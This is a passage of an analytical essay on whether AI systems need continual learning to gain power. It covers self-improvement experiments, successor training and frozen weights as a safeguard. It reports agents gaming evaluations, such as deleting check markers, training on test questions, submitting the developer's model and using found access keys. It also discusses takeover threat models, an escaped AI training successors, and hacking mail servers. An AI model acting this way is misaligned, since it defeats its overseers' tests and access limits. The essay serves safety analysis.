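Much of this case depends on what models already know from training. Amodei pointed out that a model knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and electronics, and said that this breadth alone might make models better than people at everything. His best evidence came from programming, where some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves, and where customers' main complaints about Claude Code do not include its unfamiliarity with their software.

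Patel replied that programmers have an unusual advantage, because the existing code serves as a written memory of the work. Amodei thought this supported his case. A new programmer might take six months to understand a large codebase, while the model had simply read it. I think both were right, but about different workplaces. Reading can replace months of experience where the records are nearly complete, but Patel doubted that many other jobs keep such records.

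Even in programming, the benefit was hard to measure. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working on software they already knew well, felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20 per cent less done. One would expect a model's lack of local knowledge to hurt most here, because the developers had that knowledge themselves, but the study did not separate this from the models' other weaknesses. Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable and estimated the overall speed-up at 15 to 20 per cent, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months before. He has an interest in the answer, but a company trying to promote its tools would be unlikely to choose so modest a number.

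In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, his reply to Patel's 2025 essay, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, objected to comparing models with human employees. He likened AI companies to aircraft makers who have stopped trying to build a bird and want to turn the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a Boeing 737 as fast as possible. He argued that language models reason and that systems built on them will learn continually, though neither in the way humans do. He thought ChatGPT's memory was already much better than it had been, and expected stronger models to make such features seem magical within 18 months. He argued that companies only had to keep scaling up.

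Aeroplanes show that a machine can match an animal's ability by other means. But people could see the Wright brothers' machine fly, whereas Patel complained that his tools did not improve. A 737 also can't do everything a bird can, such as land on a branch, and if Patel is right about office work, much of it requires abilities that frozen models lack.

### Better notes and more patient teachers

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered Patel's essay almost line by line in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He agreed that nobody had solved continual learning, but thought models stuck at the level of 2025 would still transform the economy, because people would reorganise work around what the models could do.

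Mowshowitz suspected that many of Patel's difficulties came from how he used the tools. If a model wrote well only after seeing four paragraphs of Patel's style, Patel could start each session with a collection of such paragraphs. A comment beside the code could record the reason for an improvement so that Claude Code would not undo it. Mowshowitz wasn't sure this worked yet.

Unlike a real music teacher, the teacher in Patel's saxophone analogy can give each student millions of words of instruction, and can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as she likes. Mowshowitz was confident that with enough attempts he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. The skill would then be in the program, which changes the task somewhat, though an employer who wants music may not care.

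He also thought people expected too much from AI tools given how little effort they put into teaching them. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of residency, and many employees cost more than they bring in for years. Nobody had put that much effort into teaching an AI tool one job, partly because a better model would soon make the work pointless. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Mowshowitz bet that Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of a video editor's job if someone gave it as much attention as a new editor gets in six months and built up copious notes. He also asked what use learning on the fly would be if a new model replaced the old one every two months. Notes have an advantage in that case because the new model can read them, while changes to the old model's weights would be lost.

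There is some evidence that waiting for the next model works. Patel rated his tools five out of ten in June 2025. By February 2026 he was giving them perhaps seven for picking clips from a transcript, and Mowshowitz expected nine reasonably soon. The tools had improved because companies released better models, though Patel still could not coach them as he would an employee. The ratings are one man's impressions.

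Better models may also make better use of notes. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, earlier models tended to bring up saved notes where they didn't belong. Given an irrelevant note about apples, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it, while Claude ignored it. A system that uses only the notes relevant to its current task can keep far more notes.

Mowshowitz's remedies mostly depend on a person who knows what is worth writing down. He said of Claude Code that the fix works especially well if the user notices what needs preserving. A good human editor notices this herself. An employer can have a manager do it with little inconvenience, but an AI system gaining power against people's wishes would have to decide what had gone wrong and write the lesson down without help. Mowshowitz also claimed there was another easy way round the problem, but he deliberately left it out, so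 nobody can assess it.

### Fitting six months into the input

A system that could keep everything would need to make fewer judgements about what to save. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a screen recording uses 500 tokens a second, at two images a second and 250 tokens per image. At that rate, a context window of one million tokens holds about half an hour of work, and one of ten million holds about six hours.

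Marta's six months come to roughly a thousand working hours, or 1.8 billion tokens at that rate. A record of words alone would be much smaller. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds 60,000. If we round that up to 100,000 tokens a day, her roughly 125 working days come to 12.5 million tokens. The largest context windows available at the start of 2026, at one to two million tokens, would hold two to four weeks of this record.

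Amodei told Kantrowitz that nothing in principle prevented a context window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. That is about ten times the length of a written record of Marta's six months. He told Patel that the obstacle is engineering. While a model works, it stores intermediate results for every token in its context, and these fill the memory of expensive chips.

Engineering problems can last a long time, though. Epoch AI found that context lengths had been growing thirtyfold a year, but Patel told Amodei that they had stayed in about the same range for about two years. Google had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take ten million tokens but did not release it because of the cost.

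A model can also have a record of its work and fail to learn from it. Epoch AI notes that models can become incoherent well before their windows are full, as some have when running simulated shops, and that they can keep returning to earlier mistakes until the user gives up and opens a new chat. It proposes that models use idle time to review their recent work and draw connections. Instead of text, a model could keep a compressed set of its intermediate results, which might preserve some of what Marta knows but can't put into words. The weights would stay the same throughout.

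*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes today's AI systems as having two kinds of superhuman memory, one in the weights and one in the context window, with no path between them. Experiments can test whether a good enough context window makes that path unnecessary, for instance by comparing saved notes with weight updates or by having models play unfamiliar games such as those in ARC-AGI-3.

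### Facts that no training data contain

A model can read a great deal about universities without learning that a particular bursar rejects requests after the fifteenth. This is the most serious difficulty for anyone who expects general knowledge to replace local experience. Amodei's answer was that the system would find out such details for itself. In his example, an AI video editor would watch Patel's old interviews, read what people wrote about them online, study the history of edits, and ask Patel and his staff questions.

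General knowledge helps a good deal with this. Someone who had run three other university departments would ask about the bursar in her first week, because she had dealt with bursars before. A model that has read about thousands of organisations should also have some idea of what to ask, and it can read ten years of email in a morning. If those emails include the refused requests, it may see the pattern sooner than Marta did.

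But someone has to have recorded the facts, and the system has to have access to them. Epoch AI's proposal would require companies to digitise much more of what happens at work. Mowshowitz thinks they could, and that other workplaces could start writing things down as programmers do. This seems likely for procedures and preferences, but less so for influence. The department head's deputy may not want anyone to document how much depends on her, and the South Texas boss who helped Lyndon Johnson had even stronger reasons to leave no records.

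Similarly, *Why we need continual learning*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, accepts that in-context learning is sufficient when the answer, or pieces of it, already exist somewhere. It reports a strong argument that models need to update their weights for real discovery, for contests with an adversary, and for knowledge too tacit to express. The firm invests in AI companies, so it is not a neutral judge of which technology the world needs. Its example of discovery was new mathematics, where AI systems have since had hundreds of successes, though not every system involved necessarily kept its weights fixed while it worked. The other two cases matter more for power. An opponent who notices what the system is doing changes tactics, and the new tactics won't be in any existing record.

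On the other hand, a system willing to break the rules could read things that no new employee sees. With access to the university's mail server, it could compare what the professor tells his colleagues with what he tells his wife. Skill at hacking would then make up for some missing experience, and the system would need to learn on the job only what people had never typed.

### Taking over without learning

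Amodei told Patel that even without continual learning, AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year, and "maybe all" of the national security and safety implications in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* could still follow, though he didn't discuss them individually. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, has made the stronger claim that AGIs built from language models and reinforcement learning would be in an excellent position to take over without any continual learning. He thinks the takeover might be mostly peaceful, with people gradually losing influence, but could still end in permanent disempowerment or extinction.

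His main reason is that such systems could build so much. Even without very long contexts, he thinks they are probably enough for an industrial explosion that would build more than 400 terawatts of data centres by 2050, if nothing more dramatic happened first. That is about twenty times humanity's current total rate of energy use. Systems that could do this would be running much of the world's industry, and Nesov expects them to be in a position to take over well before the growth reached that scale. His scenario resembles the slower of Baum's two routes, in which people keep handing over more of the economy because it is profitable.

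Nesov also separates two things that people call continual learning. In his view, pretraining gives a model general but shallow intelligence. Reinforcement learning gives it deep and creative skill, but only at tasks its developers have chosen and prepared by hand. Most current discussion of continual learning is about something like an unlimited context window, which would let a model adapt to a particular job at the shallow level. A deep version would change the model's weights and add skills as good as those from reinforcement learning, without damaging the old ones.

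He therefore expects early continual learning to be worth a lot of money and to put many people out of work, perhaps enough to alarm politicians, without making AI notably more likely to take over. The deep kind worries him much more, because it would probably let AI systems redesign their own architecture. He also thinks the shallow kind, though apparently harmless, might lead to the deep kind in small steps.

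Much of what Marta learns about her office would be shallow in this sense. Once somebody has noticed that the bursar has a deadline, knowing about it takes no great skill. Johnson's ability to win an election is probably deep. So a frozen system might get its local facts from notes and its deep skills from training, and no copy would have to learn a profession while practising it. Developers would fill the gaps by hand, one skill at a time. As evidence that this can work, Nesov cites the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Their results suggested to him that reinforcement learning can produce superhuman ability at whatever narrow skill it is applied to.

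The mathematical evidence doesn't extend to skills that nobody can rehearse, and Nesov seems aware of this. He has argued that AGI before about 2029 would require a way to make reinforcement learning general, which continual learning would not necessarily provide. His takeover argument assumes systems that are already AGIs, whereas Patel mainly doubted whether frozen models could become that capable. If we grant Nesov's assumption, we have good reason to accept that freezing the weights would not prevent a takeover, but it is much harder to get from today's models to AGI.

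### Longer tasks

The tasks that AI systems can carry out have been getting longer without continual learning. When Nesov made the distinction, one reader objected that continual learning would surely be dangerous because it would greatly lengthen those tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled human needs to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

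This is an increase of more than 270 times in about three years. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and a correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR also measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider the figures robust, so they do little to show how much further the trend has gone. Even a much larger error would still leave a very large increase.

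The increase is relevant to Ryan Greenblatt's objection, in the reply to Patel that Zvi reprinted, that failure to learn was not the main thing holding models back. He said in 2025 that AI systems doing software engineering on their own could not match a human who had three hours. Models have since become far better at keeping a long task on course, with weights that stayed fixed during the task. This is good evidence that a system can act independently for a day or two without lasting learning.

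METR's sixteen-hour horizon is much weaker evidence about six months of work. Sixteen hours is two working days, and a model can succeed half the time at two-day tasks without being any better at the hundredth than at the first. METR's measure would give the same horizon to a system that learned from each task and to one that forgot it, if they performed equally well at the start. Marta's first budget might well take her two days, but she became valuable because of what she knew by her third.

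The length of tasks that models could complete grew from minutes to hours because engineers trained one new model after another, and the pace of that growth depended on how quickly they could do so. No single model improved that much. GPT-4, for example, was no better at long tasks after a year of use than on the day of its release.

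## Whether a frozen model could fine-tune itself or train a successor

GPT-4 never improved at long tasks, but OpenAI's engineers could still replace it with a model that was better at them. If an AI system could do those engineers' work, it might not have to learn on the job itself. It could work out which skill it lacked, train a new version that had it, and hand the task to that version. People who argue this way can accept that gaining power requires learning on the job, but they deny that freezing the weights permanently prevents AI from learning this way, because a system that cannot learn might still build one that can. Being unable to learn would then delay a takeover but not prevent it.

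Building a system that can learn might mean retraining or invention, which is much harder. In retraining, the system turns its recent findings into training data, so that its successor starts with that knowledge in its weights. If the AI assistant in Marta's office did this every night, each version would be frozen during the day, but the series would learn about the bursar with a delay of a few hours. In invention, the system finds a better method of learning, so that its successor can master an unfamiliar office as quickly as Marta did. The experiments so far are mostly about retraining or something even simpler.

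### Writing the training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own training data, a method they call SEAL. It works through two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes what the researchers call a self-edit, for example a list of statements that follow from the passage. Ordinary fine-tuning on the self-edit then changes the weights:

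θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

Here θ is the old weights, SE is the self-edit, θ′ is the new weights, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given examples. The outer loop tests the updated model on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again, and rewards the self-edits that raised its score. After a few rounds, the model writes notes that it learns more from.

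The researchers tried SEAL on a Qwen model with seven billion weights. Before any update, it answered about 33 per cent of the questions correctly, and fine-tuning on the passage itself hardly helped. Fine-tuning on the model's own notes raised the score to about 40 per cent, and practice in the outer loop raised it to 47. Fine-tuning on notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave a slightly lower score, so the small model had learned to prepare its own training material about as well as a large one could.

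Of these experiments, this one is closest to what Marta's assistant would need, because the passages contained facts that the model was supposed to keep. But when Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, the model gradually lost what it had learned from earlier passages. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is an old problem with changing a network's weights. An assistant with the same weakness could learn the bursar's deadline in October and forget it by March.

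The outer loop also needs questions with known answers. Someone in Marta's department would have to write a test on how the bursar behaves, and anyone who could write it would already know most of what the assistant was supposed to find out. After the outer loop has finished, the model can write self-edits about new passages without such a test. How good its self-edits about an office are would depend on how much an office resembles the passages it practised on.

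### Rewriting the code around the model

A system can also improve without changing its model's weights. An AI agent consists of a model and a program that gives it tools, passes it instructions and determines what happens after each step. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites this program. It is partly named after computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change would help. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of proving that they would help, as in natural selection.

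The system starts with one coding agent. In each round it picks an agent from its archive, shows it records of its own failures, and has it write a change to its own code. It then tests the changed agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works. It keeps agents with mediocre scores because a change that looks useless can lead to a better one several rounds later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent.

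These gains built on one another. The successful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine that produced several solutions and chose among them. The underlying model understood no more about programming in the last round than in the first, so its limits would presumably have stopped the process eventually.

The experiment also showed how much the results depend on the test. The researchers once asked the system to stop its model from claiming to have run tools it had never run. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers the researchers used to check for this. Tests that are hard to cheat already exist for programming problems, but a score for tact or political judgement would probably be much easier to cheat.

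### Editing the numbers

In direct editing, a model changes a network's weights by its own reasoning, without any training. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, describing how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this to much smaller networks. According to Hindustan Times, Astra worked out from the weights alone that one network had learned to play the video game Pong, and wrote the weights of another that could play Go.

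The result that attracted the most attention involved a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights, which tended to repeat itself until it ran out of room, without giving an answer. Astra traced the repetition to a cause in the weights and changed 0.016 per cent of them, or about 130,000. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The Czech technology site Root.cz points out that most of this gain came from removing a fault, and that the model did not learn any new mathematics. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) adds that Astra could not improve Google's tiny Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself and so lacked that fault.

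Astra is also thousands of times larger than the language models it edited. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who had no part in the work, told Hindustan Times that the ability probably emerged only because Astra's training had included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. If so, the edits show how much a frozen model can do with knowledge it already has, but they are weaker evidence of whether it could invent a new kind of learning.

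Two weeks later, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model had done this to itself. They gave a Qwen model access to its own 27 billion weights, a set of its graded answers to practice problems, and a workspace for running code. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session, with and without a proposed change, and the researchers' software blocked any attempt at ordinary training. Before the model submitted a change, the software tested the change once on problems that the session could not otherwise use. The model could then submit or withdraw it.

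In eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised the model's accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 problems it had never seen, with eight answers to each. Another raised accuracy by 4.0 points, and the third by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

The experiment by Fan and colleagues shows that the model could improve itself once, but leaves open whether the improved model could do it again. Every session started from the original weights, so the second and third edits did not build on the ones before. Fan and colleagues write that the model in use only gets better over these sessions, and the line on their chart never falls, but the chart shows three separate attempts at the same problem, each replacing the last. If the attempts were independent, they would come out in rising order one time in six by luck.

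The improvement was also the same kind as Astra's. In an earlier session with a tighter length limit, the model found that about 80 per cent of its answers hit the limit before they were finished, while 96 per cent of those it finished were correct. On one of the later test problems, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times. The best edit changed one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers hit the limit afterwards. The model could already do the mathematics, and the edit helped it finish more of its answers. A fact such as the bursar's deadline isn't in the weights to begin with, so an edit of this kind couldn't supply it.

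The earlier session shows more clearly how the model reasoned. A network represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The model compared the hidden states behind answers that finished with those behind answers that didn't, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction u. It then weakened that direction slightly in two of the network's matrices:

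W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

W is a matrix of weights, and the formula removes 5 per cent of whatever W contributes along u. The model had first tried similar changes in later layers, which made things worse, so it moved to an earlier layer. The edit gained only 1.1 points on the unseen problems, but the process looks very much like ordinary research. Among smaller models in the same family, the one with two billion weights made no edit, and those with four and nine billion added random noise to their weights. The nine-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

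In a second task, Fan and colleagues overwrote part of one layer in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with noise, after which the copy solved nothing. They told the intact model only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged matrix, in which the largest weight was 1,397 times the typical one, and reduced the extreme values. This raised the copy's score to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the intact model. The score would have reached 55 per cent if the model had changed only the damaged matrix, but it also trimmed 19 others that didn't need it. Because the undamaged model did all the reasoning, it was more like a healthy physician treating an identical twin than a sick physician treating himself, which is the researchers' comparison.

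The Rio Times found no independent replication by 26 November, and all of this evidence comes from one family of models. The result still matters because the best sessions ran for only a few hours on a single graphics chip, using a model that anyone can download.

### Running ordinary training

The most conventional option is for an AI system to train a model as engineers do, by collecting data, running a training program, looking at the results and trying again. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. An agent had one chip, internet access and ten hours to raise a small base model's score on a particular test as far as it could. The study used four base models and seven tests, which covered mathematics, science, programming, the use of software tools, creative writing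 and health advice.

In one run, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Google model to program. Its first attempt at training used about 200,000 examples and hit a time limit after almost six hours. Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples, got a training run to finish, fixed a missing file that kept the new model from loading, and used the remaining time for a slightly larger training run. The Google model went from solving none of the test problems to solving 37 per cent. The agent's side of the work cost $4.62.

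The best agent in March 2026 scored 23.2 per cent overall, against 51.1 for the versions that the models' own developers had released. The untrained models scored 18.1 with only a few worked examples in the prompt, so the agent's result was just 5.1 points better than prompting alone. The agents did much better on narrow targets. One brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scored 67. But the agent only had to do well on that test, whereas Google had wanted an assistant that could do many things.

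The gap has since narrowed. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, gives results for three of the four base models. On one of them, Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5 per cent against 44.8 for the official version, starting from a base of 4.5. That closes about four-fifths of the distance, whereas the best agent in March had closed a little over a third across all four models. The comparison is rough, because one base model may be easier than the average of four, but the direction is clear. The Qwen3-4B results also vary a great deal from one test to the next:

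| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol's version (%) | Official version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.6 | 49.2 |

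The agent did best on tasks where a program can check for an exact answer and worst at creative writing, where another model judges the result. We would expect this from the earlier argument about rehearsable domains. If the pattern holds for larger models, the easiest skills for an AI system to give a successor would be those AI systems are already good at, and the hardest would be anything like Marta's feel for a meeting.

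Post-training, however, is easy to rehearse. A developer can set up the same small model a thousand times, let agents train it in different ways, and measure which ways worked. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) takes a similar approach, generating many post-training tasks and recording agents as they work through them. Developers can then use those records to train a model to do post-training better. Models can therefore improve at training other models through the same methods that improved their coding, even if those methods would not work for elections.

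None of these agents trained its own successor. They were among the strongest models in the world, and they were training models with at most four billion weights, with plenty of data and advice online from people who had done it before. Teaching a much weaker model is a different problem from producing one that surpasses its teacher. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, downloading the developers' finished version and submitting it as their own, or using access keys they found. Rank and colleagues caught such runs by using a separate model as a judge. If a run had trained on test questions or swapped the model, they gave it the untrained model's score. A system that misled itself in this way while training a successor would get a good score, but the successor would be less capable than the score indicated.

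### How much AI research AI already does

Training a model is only one part of AI research, and AI companies have begun to measure the rest. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. The exact figure may be off because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase in six months.

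Independent evidence suggests that the remaining work may be harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out similarly. Two cases can't settle much, but they fit the forecast in *AI 2027* that AI systems would become excellent at running experiments well before they were good at choosing them.

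Whether a frozen model could train a successor depends partly on whether that takes engineering or a new method of learning. Retraining Marta's assistant every night is mostly engineering, and agents can already do much of that. Inventing a new method of learning is the sort of open-ended problem on which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed. People have worked on catastrophic forgetting for decades, so solving it probably takes more than running enough of the usual experiments.

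It is also unclear whether the process would sustain itself. Suppose each new generation of AI does research s times as fast as the last, but the next improvement is h times as hard to find. If the first generation takes T months to build its successor, the next takes T × h/s. If h/s is one half and T is twelve months, the steps take twelve months, six, three and so on, and any number of generations would fit within two years. If h/s is one and a half, the steps get longer, and the third takes 27 months. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this ratio for present systems, and it could change from one generation to the next.

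But the argument about power needs only one successor that can learn on the job, not an endless series of successors. The ratio would greatly affect how soon AI became vastly more capable than people, but would matter much less for whether frozen weights rule out a takeover.

### Asking a system to invent what it lacks

Bouchard calls the whole argument a skyhook, a word the philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized for explanations that have nothing to support them. Bouchard argues that people who expect a frozen model to solve continual learning are asking a system that lacks the ability to invent it. If today's AI is bad at learning from scarce and ambiguous feedback, and AI research consists largely of such learning, then the weakness that holds AI back in Marta's office will also hold it back in the laboratory.

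A system doesn't need to learn like Marta to produce one that does, because builders often lack the abilities of what they build. People who are slow at arithmetic have built fast calculators. Evolution cannot plan or study, yet it produced brains that can do both. In-context learning appeared in language models as a by-product of training them to predict text, and nobody first had to be able to read two million tokens in one go.

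The objection is much stronger when applied to AI research. A research programme lasts for months or years, and good researchers learn along the way which negative results to trust, which colleague's code to check twice, and which failed ideas deserve another try. A frozen model would have to get all this from notes. If Patel is right that notes don't preserve enough of what a model picks up about his podcast, they would probably fail here too.

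AI research suits a frozen model better than a podcast or an election does, though. Nearly everything in it is already text or code, researchers can repeat an experiment with one thing changed, and many results come back within hours. Progress in learning can also be measured, for instance with Patel's test on unfamiliar video games, and an AI system could use such a test to compare thousands of candidate designs. The best candidates would be good at learning games, but they might not be good at learning to work in an office. The companies' present methods face the same uncertainty about transfer, so training a successor this way would only postpone the question by one generation.

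People can also supply the on-the-job learning that the AI lacks. At Anthropic, human researchers still lead most of the work. If AI systems took over the engineering while people chose the experiments, those people could test far more ideas in a year. Companies have also had little reason so far to put most of their effort into a fundamentally different method, since scaling up the present one keeps producing better models. If scaling stopped working, many researchers and chips would become available to look for a new method, along with AI systems much better at research than any before.

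The objection is strongest when a frozen system is acting against people's wishes, because it couldn't ask a team of experts which result to believe. It would have to do the research unaided or wait for a company to do it.

### Compute, weights and a test

A system that knew how to build a better successor would still need the computing power to do it. Fan and colleagues' model could work on a single chip only because it was small. Developers use thousands of chip-hours to post-train even models of the size Rank and colleagues used, and pretraining takes far more. To train a successor of its own size, a leading model would need a large part of a data centre for a long time, and the owner would normally notice.

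The system also needs access to its weights. A chatbot on a website only receives and sends text, so neither it nor its user has that access. Fan and colleagues had to deliberately give their model its weights. Access is easy to arrange for models that anyone can download, but the most capable models generally stay on their developers' computers. The systems best able to improve a model therefore generally can't work on themselves unless their developer arranges it.

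Developers automate AI research by having models help train their successors. They provide the chips, the code, the weights and a great deal of expert advice. The argument that a frozen model could train a successor is therefore most plausible when people want the successor to exist, and the resulting system could be dangerous even if no person or AI involved intended that. The argument is considerably less plausible for a copy that has escaped its developer's control and has to find everything itself.

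A test of success may be the hardest requirement to meet. All four kinds of experiment relied on one: questions about a passage, programming problems, graded mathematics, or a standard benchmark. Most of the edits that Fan and colleagues' model produced made things worse, and without graded answers it could not have identified the good ones. Suppose a system tried to build a successor that was better at handling ministers. It could test candidates on real ministers, which would be slow and carry some risk of exposure, or on simulated ministers, which might not be realistic. Building a successor does not solve the problem of contests that happen only once.

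### Whether an AI would want a successor

The argument so far has assumed that an AI system seeking power would build a more capable successor if it could. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* gives the usual reason, which is that being smarter makes almost any goal easier to achieve. It predicts that AI systems will eventually be able to change themselves, perhaps by understanding and editing their own weights, and that they will probably do so.

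The legal scholar Peter Salib disagrees. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that an AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable AI as people do. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The stronger AI starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on, and the maker is too weak to stop it. Giving the new AI the same goal might not help. If the first AI gets credit only for paper clips it makes itself, a new AI with an exact copy of that goal would care only about its own paper clips, and would be a stronger competitor for the same metal.

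Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a successor with other goals, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. It would go ahead if it could improve itself before it could see the danger, but wait if it could see the danger before it could control a successor's goals. He thinks the second case is much more likely, because people already understand the risk, which shows that roughly human intelligence is enough, but even they find it hard to control a successor's goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at about human level, at least if the choice is up to AI systems. He also argues that these systems could agree not to race, since programs can cooperate in ways that people cannot.

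Salib argues that an AI couldn't rely on changing itself in small steps and turning back if its goals began to shift, because the changed system would want to keep its new goals. This argument works against a system that overwrites itself, but it is weaker against the procedure in Fan and colleagues' experiment, where the original model stayed as it was, modified a copy, and then decided whether to keep the changes. The original can discard the copy as long as it can tell that something is wrong and the copy isn't yet powerful enough to stop it. However, a change of goals is much harder to recognise than a wrong answer in mathematics.

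Salib's reasoning also applies more to some improvements than to others. An AI that gets faster chips or runs more copies of itself becomes more powerful without changing its goals. Adding a page of facts about the bursar to its weights seems unlikely to create a rival. But a new method of learning might, because a system that keeps changing with experience may end up with goals its maker never gave it. So a cautious AI would have most reason to avoid building the kind of successor that would fill the gap Patel describes.

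But caution would only help if every system able to build a successor had it. Systems that didn't care about preserving their goals, or hadn't thought about it, would build successors first. Present systems train other models when people tell them to, as Rank and colleagues' agents did, and a company whose model declined would probably retrain it or use another. Refusing also wouldn't keep a frozen model in use, because its developer will replace it within months anyway. An AI that expected this might reasonably prefer a successor it had helped to shape.

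## The case that frozen weights are a safeguard

A developer that replaces its model every few months can test each version before anyone relies on it, and the weights don't change after the tests. Some AI safety researchers consider this a valuable protection and worry that it would disappear if AI systems learned on the job. Their argument applies even to a frozen model that already has the skills to gain power, because people can trust it more if it cannot change after they have checked it.

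Companies freeze weights for practical reasons, and the safety benefit is a by-product. A company can serve many users at once from a single set of weights, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains, and would lose much of this efficiency if each customer's copy changed separately. Training on live conversations also risks catastrophic forgetting. Companies might stop freezing weights for equally practical reasons.

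### What freezing protects

Freezing a model's weights lets testers examine the same version that people will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a government institute that tests whether a model can help someone develop a biological weapon. If the weights are frozen, the institute's findings hold until the developer releases a new version.

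The article then describes a hypothetical programming assistant whose weights change whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. Some users respond to a refusal by saying that they test security for a living, and many of them are telling the truth. An assistant that learned from satisfied users would gradually refuse less, even though nobody had attacked it. It would also learn ways of breaking into software from security researchers who had good reasons to discuss them. After six months, the safety report would no longer describe the model in use.

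Freezing also limits the damage from a bad session. Suppose a professor in Marta's department spends an afternoon convincing the AI assistant that the spending rules don't apply to him. If nobody saves the conversation, none of it carries over to the next morning, and the professor has to start again. The assistant also loses any strange conclusion it reached by itself. But it loses everything useful it learned that afternoon in the same way, which is the handicap Patel complains about.

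A third benefit is that frozen weights help keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Developers can filter dangerous material, such as certain research on viruses, from the training data. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), part of a series on the online forum LessWrong, argues that this works partly because a frozen model can absorb only a limited amount in one session. It cites O'Brien and colleagues (2025) as evidence that filtering is currently the strongest defence against people who fine-tune a model to give it dangerous abilities. A system that kept learning could pick up the missing material over months. A malicious user could also supply it one piece at a time, which would be harder to detect than a complete set of fine-tuning data.

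This benefit will probably shrink even if the weights stay frozen. A model with a search engine and a context window of two million tokens can already read much of what its developer left out, and longer windows would let it read more.

Finally, a frozen model's goals can't drift through practice, because its reinforcement learning ended before release. It could sell insurance for a year without any change to its weights that would make it more likely to mislead customers. The LessWrong series calls the general benefit a last-mover advantage, because developers train a model to be safe before they release it and no later training can undo their work.

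Freezing the weights preserves the model as it was at release, including its faults. Cotra's Alex already intends to deceive people when it leaves the lab, and it behaves well in tests because it understands the tests. Freezing Alex would preserve that intention. It would also preserve any weakness that attackers discovered, so the same attack would work on every copy until the developer released a new version.

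### Jobs, reflection and shared memory

Samuel Knoche points out in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that many AI safety methods assume frozen weights. It is already hard to guarantee that a fixed model will respond safely to every input, and much harder if the model keeps modifying itself. The AI researcher Stephanie Chan made a similar point in a 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* She connected the problem to catastrophic forgetting and to the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, in which changing one belief can force changes to others that seemed barely related.

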